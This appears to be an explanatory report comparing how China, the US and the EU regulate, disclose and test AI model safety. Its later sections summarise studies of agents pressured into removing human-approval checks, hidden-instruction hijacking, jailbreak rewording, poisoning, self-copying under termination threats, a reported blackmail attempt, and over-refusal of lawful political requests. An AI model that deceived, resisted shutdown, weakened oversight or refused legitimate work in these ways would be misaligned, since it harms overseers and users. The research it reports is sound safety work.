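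The developer defines "risk tiers" for each danger. The Code, as quoted by METR, says these tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer then decides what would make the risk acceptable and adds a safety margin for what it doesn't know. For example, if its tests often underestimate a model's skill at hacking, it should act before the measured skill reaches the dangerous tier. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it by adding safeguards or by restricting or withholding the model.

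The Code also expects independent outside evaluators to test the model. It makes exceptions if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. It must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall a model.

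An engineer who designs paper guillotines would recognise much of this: an acceptable level of risk, a margin for uncertainty, a technical file and sometimes an independent check. The Code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. But a standard sets the guillotine's limit at one dangerous failure in ten million hours, whereas an AI developer under the Code sets its own acceptance criteria and chooses its own evaluators. Those criteria can be "measurable" without specifying a failure rate, since a developer can measure whether a model completes a set of hacking tasks.

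### One company, two definitions of catastrophe

OpenAI has also written a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's law and the European Code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as its own policy, so readers can compare two texts by the same company about the same models.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with the law in California and the EU |
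| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion lost in one incident |
| Areas | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking, several kinds of weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control |

The second framework's financial threshold is at least 200 times lower, and manipulation is one of its main categories. The documents' different purposes can explain this, but OpenAI's history and its staff's beliefs can't, because they are the same in both cases. A researcher who compared the Preparedness Framework with a Chinese filing might conclude that Americans ignore everything short of a mass-casualty disaster, but that wouldn't explain why the same company uses a much lower threshold elsewhere.

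The legal framework's higher tiers for hacking and biological weapons repeat the wording of OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds almost exactly. The law evidently widened the list of harms, while OpenAI kept its existing descriptions of dangerous abilities. This resembles the effect of set-up costs in Pierson's account of path dependence, since rewriting the thresholds would also have meant changing the tests used with them. But the thresholds date from 2025 and show no obvious influence from an early customer.

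In its approach to manipulation, OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better protection against influence campaigns than testing before release. This preference could come from social networks, which have usually dealt with such campaigns in the same way. But there is also a good practical reason for it, since an influence campaign involves many accounts and real audiences, and a tester who questions a model in a laboratory can't observe either.

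### Early uses or the purpose of the text

The Chinese standard's political categories, keyword library and monitoring staff closely match the rules that officials developed for news feeds and other online platforms. This is the best match between an early use and a current text in any of the three regions. But it is limited evidence of influence, because any government that screens chatbots for political content might start with a list of forbidden subjects and keywords, even without those earlier rules. The filing system is more distinctive, and its history is better documented.

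Police work has had much less influence. The 2025 standard treats policing as a sensitive use, adding "public security" and "social governance" to the 2024 list of settings that need protection appropriate to the risk, alongside medicine and finance. One would expect the opposite if the standard reflected the tolerance for false alarms in many police tenders, although it sets no numerical limit for such uses.

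The American texts fit the hypothesis badly. China's rules set fixed question counts and pass marks, while Anthropic asks for a strong argument, probably because rare catastrophes are hard to measure. The hypothesis might have led us to expect American safety rules to rely heavily on scores, since a US defence agency taught researchers to settle arguments with a score on shared test data.

AI developers outside Europe also draw on the methods of regulated industry. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI compared them with those in aviation and nuclear power and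 admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous. It adopted the idea without first having to sell regulated products such as aircraft parts or medical devices.

The texts' different purposes therefore explain most of the contrast between the Chinese standard and the American frameworks. History may have shaped those purposes, since Chinese officials set their first detailed limits for political content, while California's legislators wrote about mass deaths and billion-dollar losses. Researchers could separate the effects of purpose and history by comparing texts with the same purpose. If Chinese rules on catastrophic risk also used large question banks and a single average pass rate, even though such risks are hard to measure that way, this would be good evidence that regulators had carried over a habit from content control.

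## What developers publish about safety, counted and graded

The results a company publishes for a model are better evidence of the tests it actually ran than standards and frameworks, which describe the tests it ought to run. Two organisations have recently tried to measure how much developers publish. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted the safety results that Chinese developers had released. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives a panel's grades for nine companies on three continents. Chinese developers did badly on both measures, but one American company and the only European one also did badly in the index.

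### A count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. *研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果* (2026), an account of a Reuters story in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that a safety test result counted only if it concerned a specific model and gave a definite finding. Such findings included how often the model produced harmful output, how well it resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safeguards) and how it handled private information. A general statement that a company had trained or tested a model for safety did not count.

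| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety information, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis reported the figures 9 and 813, and a total of 31 releases with results. The other two figures come from subtraction, and the description of the 13 is an inference.

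Developers published most of the results too late to help anyone decide whether to start using the model. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 and published safety tests of it that September, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an assessment by a university research centre, quotes DeepSeek's admission in the same material that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have learned from them indirectly. A count of safety results leaves out this kind of openness about training data.

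The overall rate of 3.6% is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies released an average of about 95 models each, and Chinese developers often publish one model in several sizes and versions. A company that released a large model with nine smaller versions, and published thorough tests of only the large one, would score 10% even though it had tested the model most likely to cause serious harm. If only 100 of the 857 releases were major models, and all 31 results belonged to them, the rate for major models would be 31%. There is still some reason to count the smaller models, since people can download many of them and remove their safeguards.

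The starting date also lowers the rate. In 2021, ChatGPT did not exist, the first major safety framework was two years away, and few developers anywhere were publishing this kind of test. An average over the whole period is therefore a poor measure of what Chinese companies do now.

SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, so there is also no American figure to compare with the 3.6%. Reuters noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety reports, system cards or model cards for some of their major frontier models. Looking only at major models makes developers look much better than counting every release since 2021, as the 3.6% does. A fair comparison would include the many small models that Google and Meta have released.

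SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability results covering hacking, biology and loss of control for a frontier text model. This finding does not depend on the number of releases. The leading American companies have published such results for several models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) repeats the caveat that companies could have tested in private.

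The count can't show whether police work affected what Chinese developers disclose, because it leaves out SenseTime and iFlytek, the two language-model companies with a direct history of police work. It includes ByteDance, but only in totals that also cover DeepSeek and the other developers, so they don't show whether a company that began with news feeds discloses more or less than one that grew out of a hedge fund.

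### Nine companies graded

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence available up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. It used public documents, press reports, benchmark scores and a 35-question survey sent to the companies. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The overall score is an average across the domains, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

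| Company | Owner's country | Score | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
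| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | Not graded | F | No |

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. But scores among the American-owned companies differ by as much as 2.01 points, almost twice that gap. xAI scored lower than both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and without the three highest scorers the American average falls to just under 1.

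Chance is not a very good explanation for the national gap. Of the 56 ways to label three of these eight companies "Chinese", only three (about 5%) give an average as low as the real one. However, this calculation doesn't identify the cause of the gap, and it treats the companies as independent when they are not.

Nationality accounts for about 43% of the variation among the eight companies' scores, measured by squared differences from the average. With so few companies, whether founders' beliefs seem to explain the scores better depends on how one founder is classified. The AI safety community influenced the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and separating these three companies from the other five accounts for 87% of the variation. However, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, also helped to found OpenAI and had warned for years about catastrophic risks from AI. Moving xAI into the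 first group reduces the figure to 44%.

The companies' scores don't closely follow their early uses of AI either. Google, Meta and Alibaba all built their businesses on large online platforms, and they scored 2.01, 1.32 and 0.87. The companies that started without such a platform range from Mistral at 0.33 to Anthropic at 2.66. Military customers don't explain the spread. According to the Future of Life Institute, all five American-owned companies and Mistral now seek defence work, and their scores cover almost the whole range in the table, though this evidence concerns their present business rather than their early business.

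Mistral's last place would be unexpected if Europe's product-safety tradition influenced its developers. It is less surprising because the company's founders came from American laboratories. Distance from the frontier, one of the rival explanations, may also matter. The institute selected companies mainly by the capability of their models, but it also wanted at least one from each of three continents, and it kept DeepSeek even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time.

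The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November, so only seven months separate the two editions. In that time, xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F while Meta improved. If the grades reflected habits from a company's formative years, they should change more slowly. Part of the change may come from the index itself, which added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey.

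### Where the national gap almost disappears

Scores differ widely between domains, which the overall score does not show. The averages below are based on the published letter grades, converted to numbers. They are rough because an F counts as zero even if some reviewers gave a slightly higher grade.

| Domain | American-owned companies | Chinese companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
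| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The gap is widest in risk assessment, where reviewers depended on companies' own accounts of their tests. It almost disappears in current harms, where reviewers could look at benchmark scores and reported incidents instead. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta with a D- and xAI with an F. Reviewers said Alibaba's benchmark performance was stronger than they had expected, and they credited the company with properly addressing an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

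This suggests that much of the national difference comes from published documents rather than product safety. But the current-harms grades are biased against the American companies. OpenAI and Google face wrongful-death lawsuits over their chatbots, and reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. U.S. courts and newspapers make such cases easy to find. If a Chinese chatbot had contributed to a similar death, the panel might never have heard of it.

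A company can get an F in risk assessment because it tests badly or because it publishes nothing about its testing, even if that testing is excellent. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

The American leaders had serious gaps too. Reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. In such a trial, volunteers attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, some with the model's help and some without. Almost none of the companies had obtained a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, but some of that testing finished only after staff were already using the model widely.

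Developers disclose even less about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, covered 30 agents, including five from Chinese developers. Only one of those five had a published safety framework. But 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. That includes at least 20 of the 25 non-Chinese agents, so publishing no test results is normal outside China too.

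### Whose idea of disclosure

A Chinese developer that wants to launch a public chatbot reports its safety assessment to officials, who don't publish the full results. The regulator had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services by the end of October 2026, while SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 models. Services and models aren't directly comparable, but companies have clearly done much more testing than they have published.

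These private assessments can't fill the most important gap, because the Chinese standard behind them does not list biological weapons or loss of control among its risks. The Future of Life Institute also found no binding Chinese rule or standard that explicitly addresses frontier risks. A company could therefore file extensive assessments with the regulator without ever testing what SemiAnalysis was looking for.

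Some Chinese results reach the public through other organisations. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, companies could register their models for assessments in June and July. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology would then issue certificates and publicise results. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect poor results can stay away. The academy, a government think tank, also led the work behind the 2020 certificate for news recommendation and has used much the same method for these assessments. That is fair evidence of continuity in who does the testing, and another case where an institution seems to have kept a habit that is hard to find in companies.

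The state may soon take a larger part in safety testing. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had begun building their own safety benchmark in response to concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. If officials published each model's scores, foreign researchers could compare Chinese developers without relying on the developers' own reports.

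The index's criteria come largely from Western and international agreements. In its information-sharing domain, five of the ten indicators concern voluntary cooperation:

- reporting to the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China
- signing the EU's Code of Practice
- keeping the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024
- answering the institute's own survey
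- endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

There is no separate indicator for the pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), an evidence sheet from the previous edition, similarly lists the EU Code's requirements for outside evaluators alongside models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those requirements include access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It is sensible for evaluators to want this access, but a company that mainly serves Chinese users has had little reason to organise its testing around that requirement.

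The institute tried to correct for this. It gave the seven reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, and one of them, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. It also admitted that a fair comparison is difficult, because nobody knows whether American companies follow their voluntary commitments more or less faithfully than Chinese companies follow draft rules.

Removing the information-sharing domain barely improves the relative standing of the Chinese scores. On the converted grades, the gap falls from 1.13 points over all six domains to 1.09 over the other five. The choice of Western agreements in that domain therefore explains very little of the gap. The broader preference for published documents probably explains more, since it affects nearly every domain.

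Reviewers also seem to have been partly grading a country. The Future of Life Institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek three identically worded recommendations: publish a safety framework, go beyond "passive deference to regulation" and set up a whistleblower policy. It also attributes each company's rating largely to Chinese regulation. If one judgement about China influenced all three grades, the grades are not independent, and the 5% calculation above overstates how certain the national gap is.

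Measures of disclosure also provide little information about how much error a company considers acceptable. A company may publish a long system card without saying how many harmless requests it is willing to refuse to stop one dangerous answer. Another may have made that choice carefully but recorded it only in an internal document.

### What developers and observers say

Reviewers for the index thought Chinese companies had left safety to the government. They considered relying entirely on official guidance "complete passivity" for a company that wants to build highly advanced AI. If they are right, the companies treat safety mainly as compliance, and current regulation explains their behaviour better than any early customer does. But the reviewers relied on documents, and a company that publishes only what officials require will look passive regardless of what its engineers do.

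Answering the survey might have helped the three Chinese companies, but only Z.ai replied, and it still received an F for governance. Two companies outside China, xAI and Mistral, did not reply either. Reviewers could credit Meta and Google DeepMind for whistleblower protections, although neither had published a full policy, because they had taken part in the survey or had related policies online.

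*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates an unusually candid personal blog post from September by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. Liu expects AI to match that work within a year. Liu's only stated reason for continuing is that other companies would build the same systems anyway. Liu worries most about a few companies controlling the best AI, and wants the most advanced models to be cheap and open to everyone, adding, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that."

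Liu's post is one person's opinion, not company policy, but it describes a safety concern that the index would hardly capture. Liu believes that releasing a model openly reduces a risk, while an American evaluator might see the same release as a risk in itself. The post also supports the explanation from competition, since Liu feels unable to slow down while rivals continue.

Some Chinese commentators doubt that American disclosure is mainly about safety. Leikeji, a technology outlet, argues that alarming safety reports attract more attention than any product launch, and that readers assume a dangerous model is an advanced one. Its main example is the worldwide coverage of Anthropic's report that Claude had tried blackmail in a test. Such reports do attract publicity, and a company could have both motives. But if they were simply good advertising, more Chinese companies would probably have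 copied them. Those companies may fear how officials would react to a report that their model can do something dangerous.

Visitors have given a more favourable account. *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, follows its host, Nathan Labenz, through two weeks of meetings in July 2026, including the World AI Conference in Shanghai and the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing. Labenz argues against the common American view that China does not care about AI safety. These conversations can reveal concerns that never appear in a system card, but people who agree to meet a visitor interested in safety are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

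*The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, August 2026) describes two safety steps that Z.ai took within little more than a month. The company made a very large commitment to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages instead of all at once. Both steps came after the index stopped collecting evidence, so neither affected Z.ai's score of 0.88. DeepSeek operates under the same national rules and, like Z.ai, has no obvious past in police work or news feeds. If the two companies continue to diverge, neither Chinese law nor early uses of AI will explain the difference.

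## What tests of the models themselves show

Outsiders can test how a developer's models behave without relying on what the developer chooses to publish. If a country's early uses of AI had shaped all its developers alike, their models should make similar mistakes. In most tests, however, models from the same country differ from one another far more than the national averages differ. The main exception is tests about Chinese politics, and even there one Chinese company's model behaved much like the American ones.

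### Gradual pressure on office agents

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents doing office work would make an unsafe change if a user led up to it gradually. Each of the 157 test conversations gives the agent a folder of files and a series of requests. In one example, the user asks the agent to explain the rules for releasing a new AI model and to correct an outdated figure in them. The user then mentions that a release is late and that a vice-president wants it out by Friday, and finally asks the agent to weaken or remove the requirement for human approval. An attack counts as successful only if the file ends up in an unsafe state that the researchers defined in advance, whatever the agent says about it.

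An agent that never edited anything would resist every attack, so Bisconti and colleagues also calculated a "safe agency score". They subtracted the rate of unsafe changes from the rate of harmless ones and multiplied the result by the agent's success rate on harmless tasks.

| Model | Developer | Country | Successful attacks | Safe agency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | United States | 92.9% | 0.0% |
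| Seed 2.0 Lite | ByteDance | China | 87.2% | 6.3% |
| Devstral 2512 | Mistral | France | 50.6% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | 41.7% | 39.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | China | 37.8% | 26.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | China | 25.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | United States | 23.1% | 68.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | China | 20.6% | 62.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | United States | 20.5% | 45.2% |

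Attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time on average against the American models and 42.5% against the Chinese ones. Country accounts for about 1% of the variation in attack success rates among the nine models, compared with 43% of the variation in American and Chinese companies' scores in the AI Safety Index. Bisconti and colleagues found no clear relationship between regulation and agent safety, and thought developers' training decisions probably mattered more than geography. Mistral, the only EU-based developer tested, had the third most vulnerable model.

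The two most vulnerable models came from Google and ByteDance, the only developers of the nine that built their businesses on large online platforms. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 36, and the pattern would fit the idea that platform companies learned to tolerate mistakes. But both are cheap "Lite" models, and the study included no larger model from either company. A pattern noticed after seeing the results is also much weaker evidence than one predicted beforehand.

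Each model went through each conversation only once, so the study can't show how much a model's behaviour varies between attempts. The software around a model also affects the results. When Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 Codex through OpenAI's Codex software, successful attacks fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the safe agency score fell to 0.6% because the agent hardly edited anything.

Attacks that weakened human control over AI, as in the example about release approval, succeeded 93% of the time on average and at least 70% of the time against each of the nine models. These attacks look like routine administrative edits, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers rarely train or test their models to resist them. If so, developers in all three places have the same gap in their training and testing.

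The researchers, who work mostly at Italian institutions, took many of their risk categories from the AI Act and its Code of Practice. They also want the EU to use its regulatory power to spread agent safety abroad. EU rules evidently influenced what they tested, but they still reported an unflattering result for the European developer.

### Writing propaganda on request

The platform companies' poor results did not clearly recur in a different kind of test. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. A post counted as a failure if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse.

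Anthropic's models failed 9–13% of the time, Moonshot's 25%, OpenAI's 45–54% and DeepSeek's 62–67%. Google's failed 64–78% and Meta's 67%. Z.ai's model failed 76% of the time and Mistral's 88–91%, though neither company began as an online platform. The Mistral models were small, so they may not represent the company's best work.

These results can also change faster than a company's culture plausibly could. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 failed about 3% of the time, and its successor, Opus 5, failed 13%.

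Quelle and colleagues work for Pattrn, which monitors state influence campaigns. They chose Russia, China and Iran because of those governments' operations against democracies. A Chinese tester might have chosen different governments and produced a different ranking.

### Requests about Chinese politics

National differences are much larger when the subject is Chinese politics. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while none of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

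The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. Asking in English reduced refusals, but language mattered less than the model's origin, which suggests Chinese training text isn't the whole explanation either. Pan and Xu think companies' compliance with censorship rules is probably important, but caution that their comparison can't prove it.

The national difference disappears on mostly harmless material. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured refusals on Wikipedia content over three months. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (1.2%) and GPT-4.1 (3.9%).

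Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the political element more carefully in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They first compared harmful political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between the Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests. This result was not statistically significant, because 17 of the 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" would give a difference at least that large.

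They then wrote lawful, non-violent political requests and changed one feature at a time. For example, they took a request for help with a petition and changed only the location, from Beijing to Washington or an invented town.

| Request, in English | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
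| Asks for help organising people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expresses an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models refused 54% of requests for help with organising even when it was in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests only to praise it. This pattern closely matches a concern in Chinese internet rules, which have used the phrase "social mobilization capacity" since 2017. It is the best evidence from these tests that an older regulatory concern now affects how models behave.

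This still does not prove that regulation was the cause. American models showed the same two tendencies more weakly, although no Chinese official approves their release. Shared training data may be part of the reason. According to Fortune (2026), researchers found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates between 3% and nearly 10%.

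The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests instead of answering them, three of the four correctly labelled 95% as non-mobilising. The developers may therefore have chosen to make the models refuse too much because a forbidden answer would harm the developers more than an unnecessary refusal. ByteDance had reason to make that choice after its troubles in 2018. But an automated search found alternative wordings that got past about three-quarters of the refusals in English.

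In Chinese, the difference between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to about 20, partly because the same models more often gave evasive answers, such as recommending official channels. A test that counted only outright refusals would miss these answers.

Of the four models from companies under the same Chinese rules, only ByteDance's Doubao refused even to classify some requests. It refused to classify about 85% of requests about organising people in China, and none of the matched non-political ones. ByteDance is also the only one of the four developers that began with a news feed, so the result is consistent with a lasting habit. But if the model that stood out had been picked at random, it would have been ByteDance's one time in four.

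In the other comparison, Quelle and colleagues asked models to write posts making factual statements critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts stating uncontroversial political facts 96% of the time, but wrote the critical ones only 18% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from 88% to 24%, partly because Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 requests before the model could answer. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%. An earlier Z.ai model, ChatGLM, had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested, though that version came out before the generative AI rules took effect. Z.ai may be more permissive than its rivals, or it may rely more on filters that these tests did not reach.

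### The American government tests GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the successor to the AI Safety Institute at NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined the model soon after Z.ai released its weights in June. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model then. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

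The security results were mixed:

- **Hijacking.** Testers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. An automated search for new attacks took longer to succeed than it did against other open-weight models, but not as long as against closed American ones.
- **Hacking.** The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. It never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw without a stated malicious purpose.
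- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

For the hijacking and refusal tests, CAISI tested the American models with all their public safeguards, including separate filters. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters. Running them this way is a sensible test of what someone can do with downloaded weights, but it leaves out the screening that Chinese rules require of public chatbots. The tests therefore compare complete American services with only part of a Chinese one. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results.

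CAISI also measured only one kind of error in its refusal tests, counting dangerous answers but giving no figure for refusals of harmless questions. NIST's face recognition tests have long reported both kinds of error, so that norm evidently did not carry over to CAISI, a newer group in the same agency. China's national standard limits both dangerous answers and refusals of harmless questions.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and administers controls on chip exports to China. Its 2025 assessment of DeepSeek compared cost and popularity as well as security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* described the model's censorship and security weaknesses as possible risks to US national security. CAISI therefore has reasons to emphasise Chinese shortcomings, though it credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking.

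National interests also affect which models governments test, and when the public hears about it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) covered only the Chinese model's hacking ability. A former State Department official noted in Just Security that UK AISI had never before published a separate assessment of a Chinese model, and that until 2026 its publications had covered only American systems. The official also recalled that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then languished inside the government.

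### A Chinese laboratory looks for catastrophic risks

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, tested 18 models (eight Chinese, nine American and one French) for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-copying and collusion between AI agents. They did not concentrate on political content, which they presumably would have done if a tester's country determined what it tested.

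The laboratory sorted its results into three zones. Green allows ordinary release with monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and red requires developers to suspend development or release. No result was red. Every model was green for hacking and uncontrolled research, while most were yellow for manipulation. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. Most were green for deception and self-copying, and the exceptions were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The type of model seemed to matter more than the country it came from.

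Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied political refusals, published an update for the laboratory in February, covering eight Chinese and five American models. They expanded the hacking test to 32 environments and added a test of whether a model would copy itself under repeated threats of termination. They also found that making only 1–5% of a model's additional training data misleading could cause the model to be dishonest about unrelated subjects. Safety reminders gave only superficial protection when agents learned bad behavior from their own experience. The update included no new tests of biological and chemical risks, where the first results had been least conclusive.

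The laboratory's list of dangers is much closer to the European Code and the American frameworks than to China's national standard. The laboratory also used Inspect, a testing program that comes from Britain's AI Security Institute and is also used by CAISI. These similarities fit DiMaggio and Powell's account of professional networks. The laboratory has an interest in showing that safety and rapid progress are compatible, and it set its own red lines, but it left its own models out of both studies.

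### China's official benchmarks

Chinese government bodies have tested a different mix of problems. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank behind the 2020 certificate for news recommendation, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, the first round included items called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". These items resemble the fears of the AI safety community, and early customers in policing and online media probably did not ask for them.

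CAICT then published results every quarter. At the end of 2024 it tested 16 models against attacks such as hidden instructions, but its first update of 2025 covered only hallucination. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, took this as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking. He later withdrew that conclusion because he had overlooked detailed tests of how safely models write code. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025 and classed two as high-risk, nine as medium-risk, three as low-risk and one as "controllable".

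The five categories in the 2026 round are models, development platforms, applications, the use of AI for security, and infrastructure. The announcement gives few details, so it is unclear whether the round again includes the questions about seeking power.

One of CAICT's findings suggests that content control still influences its testing. In a joint test with the company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". The testers were applying an old concern about published content to the text a model produces before it answers.

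CAICT publishes most results without naming the company that received each score, which makes it hard to compare developers by their history. It also depends on an industry alliance to recruit participants, so it has a reason not to embarrass them.

The police have taken part in Chinese testing too. In December 2024, the benchmarking group SuperCLUE published a security test, developed with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, that includes attempts to get round a model's safeguards. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* also names the ministry among the affiliations of the four people behind a CAICT report. This shows that the police have some influence on AI testing, but not that they brought a tolerance for false alarms to it.

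The safety benchmark that Chinese authorities began building in July 2026 is a separate effort, led by the industry ministry. Chen reports that one of the ministry's research centres was recruiting companies and experts to help build a benchmark with six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It would cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard for generative AI. The centre has probably reused that list, which would save it from having to agree on a new one. None of the six dimensions is specifically about weapons or loss of control. The ministry is responsible for both developing and overseeing the industry, and the centre presented the benchmark partly as help with compliance.

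Chinese testers therefore differ widely in what they look for. A research laboratory tests for self-copying, while a ministry tests for content and privacy because it has to support compliance. A tester's job seems to predict what it tests for better than its country does.

### Other reasons for a good or bad score

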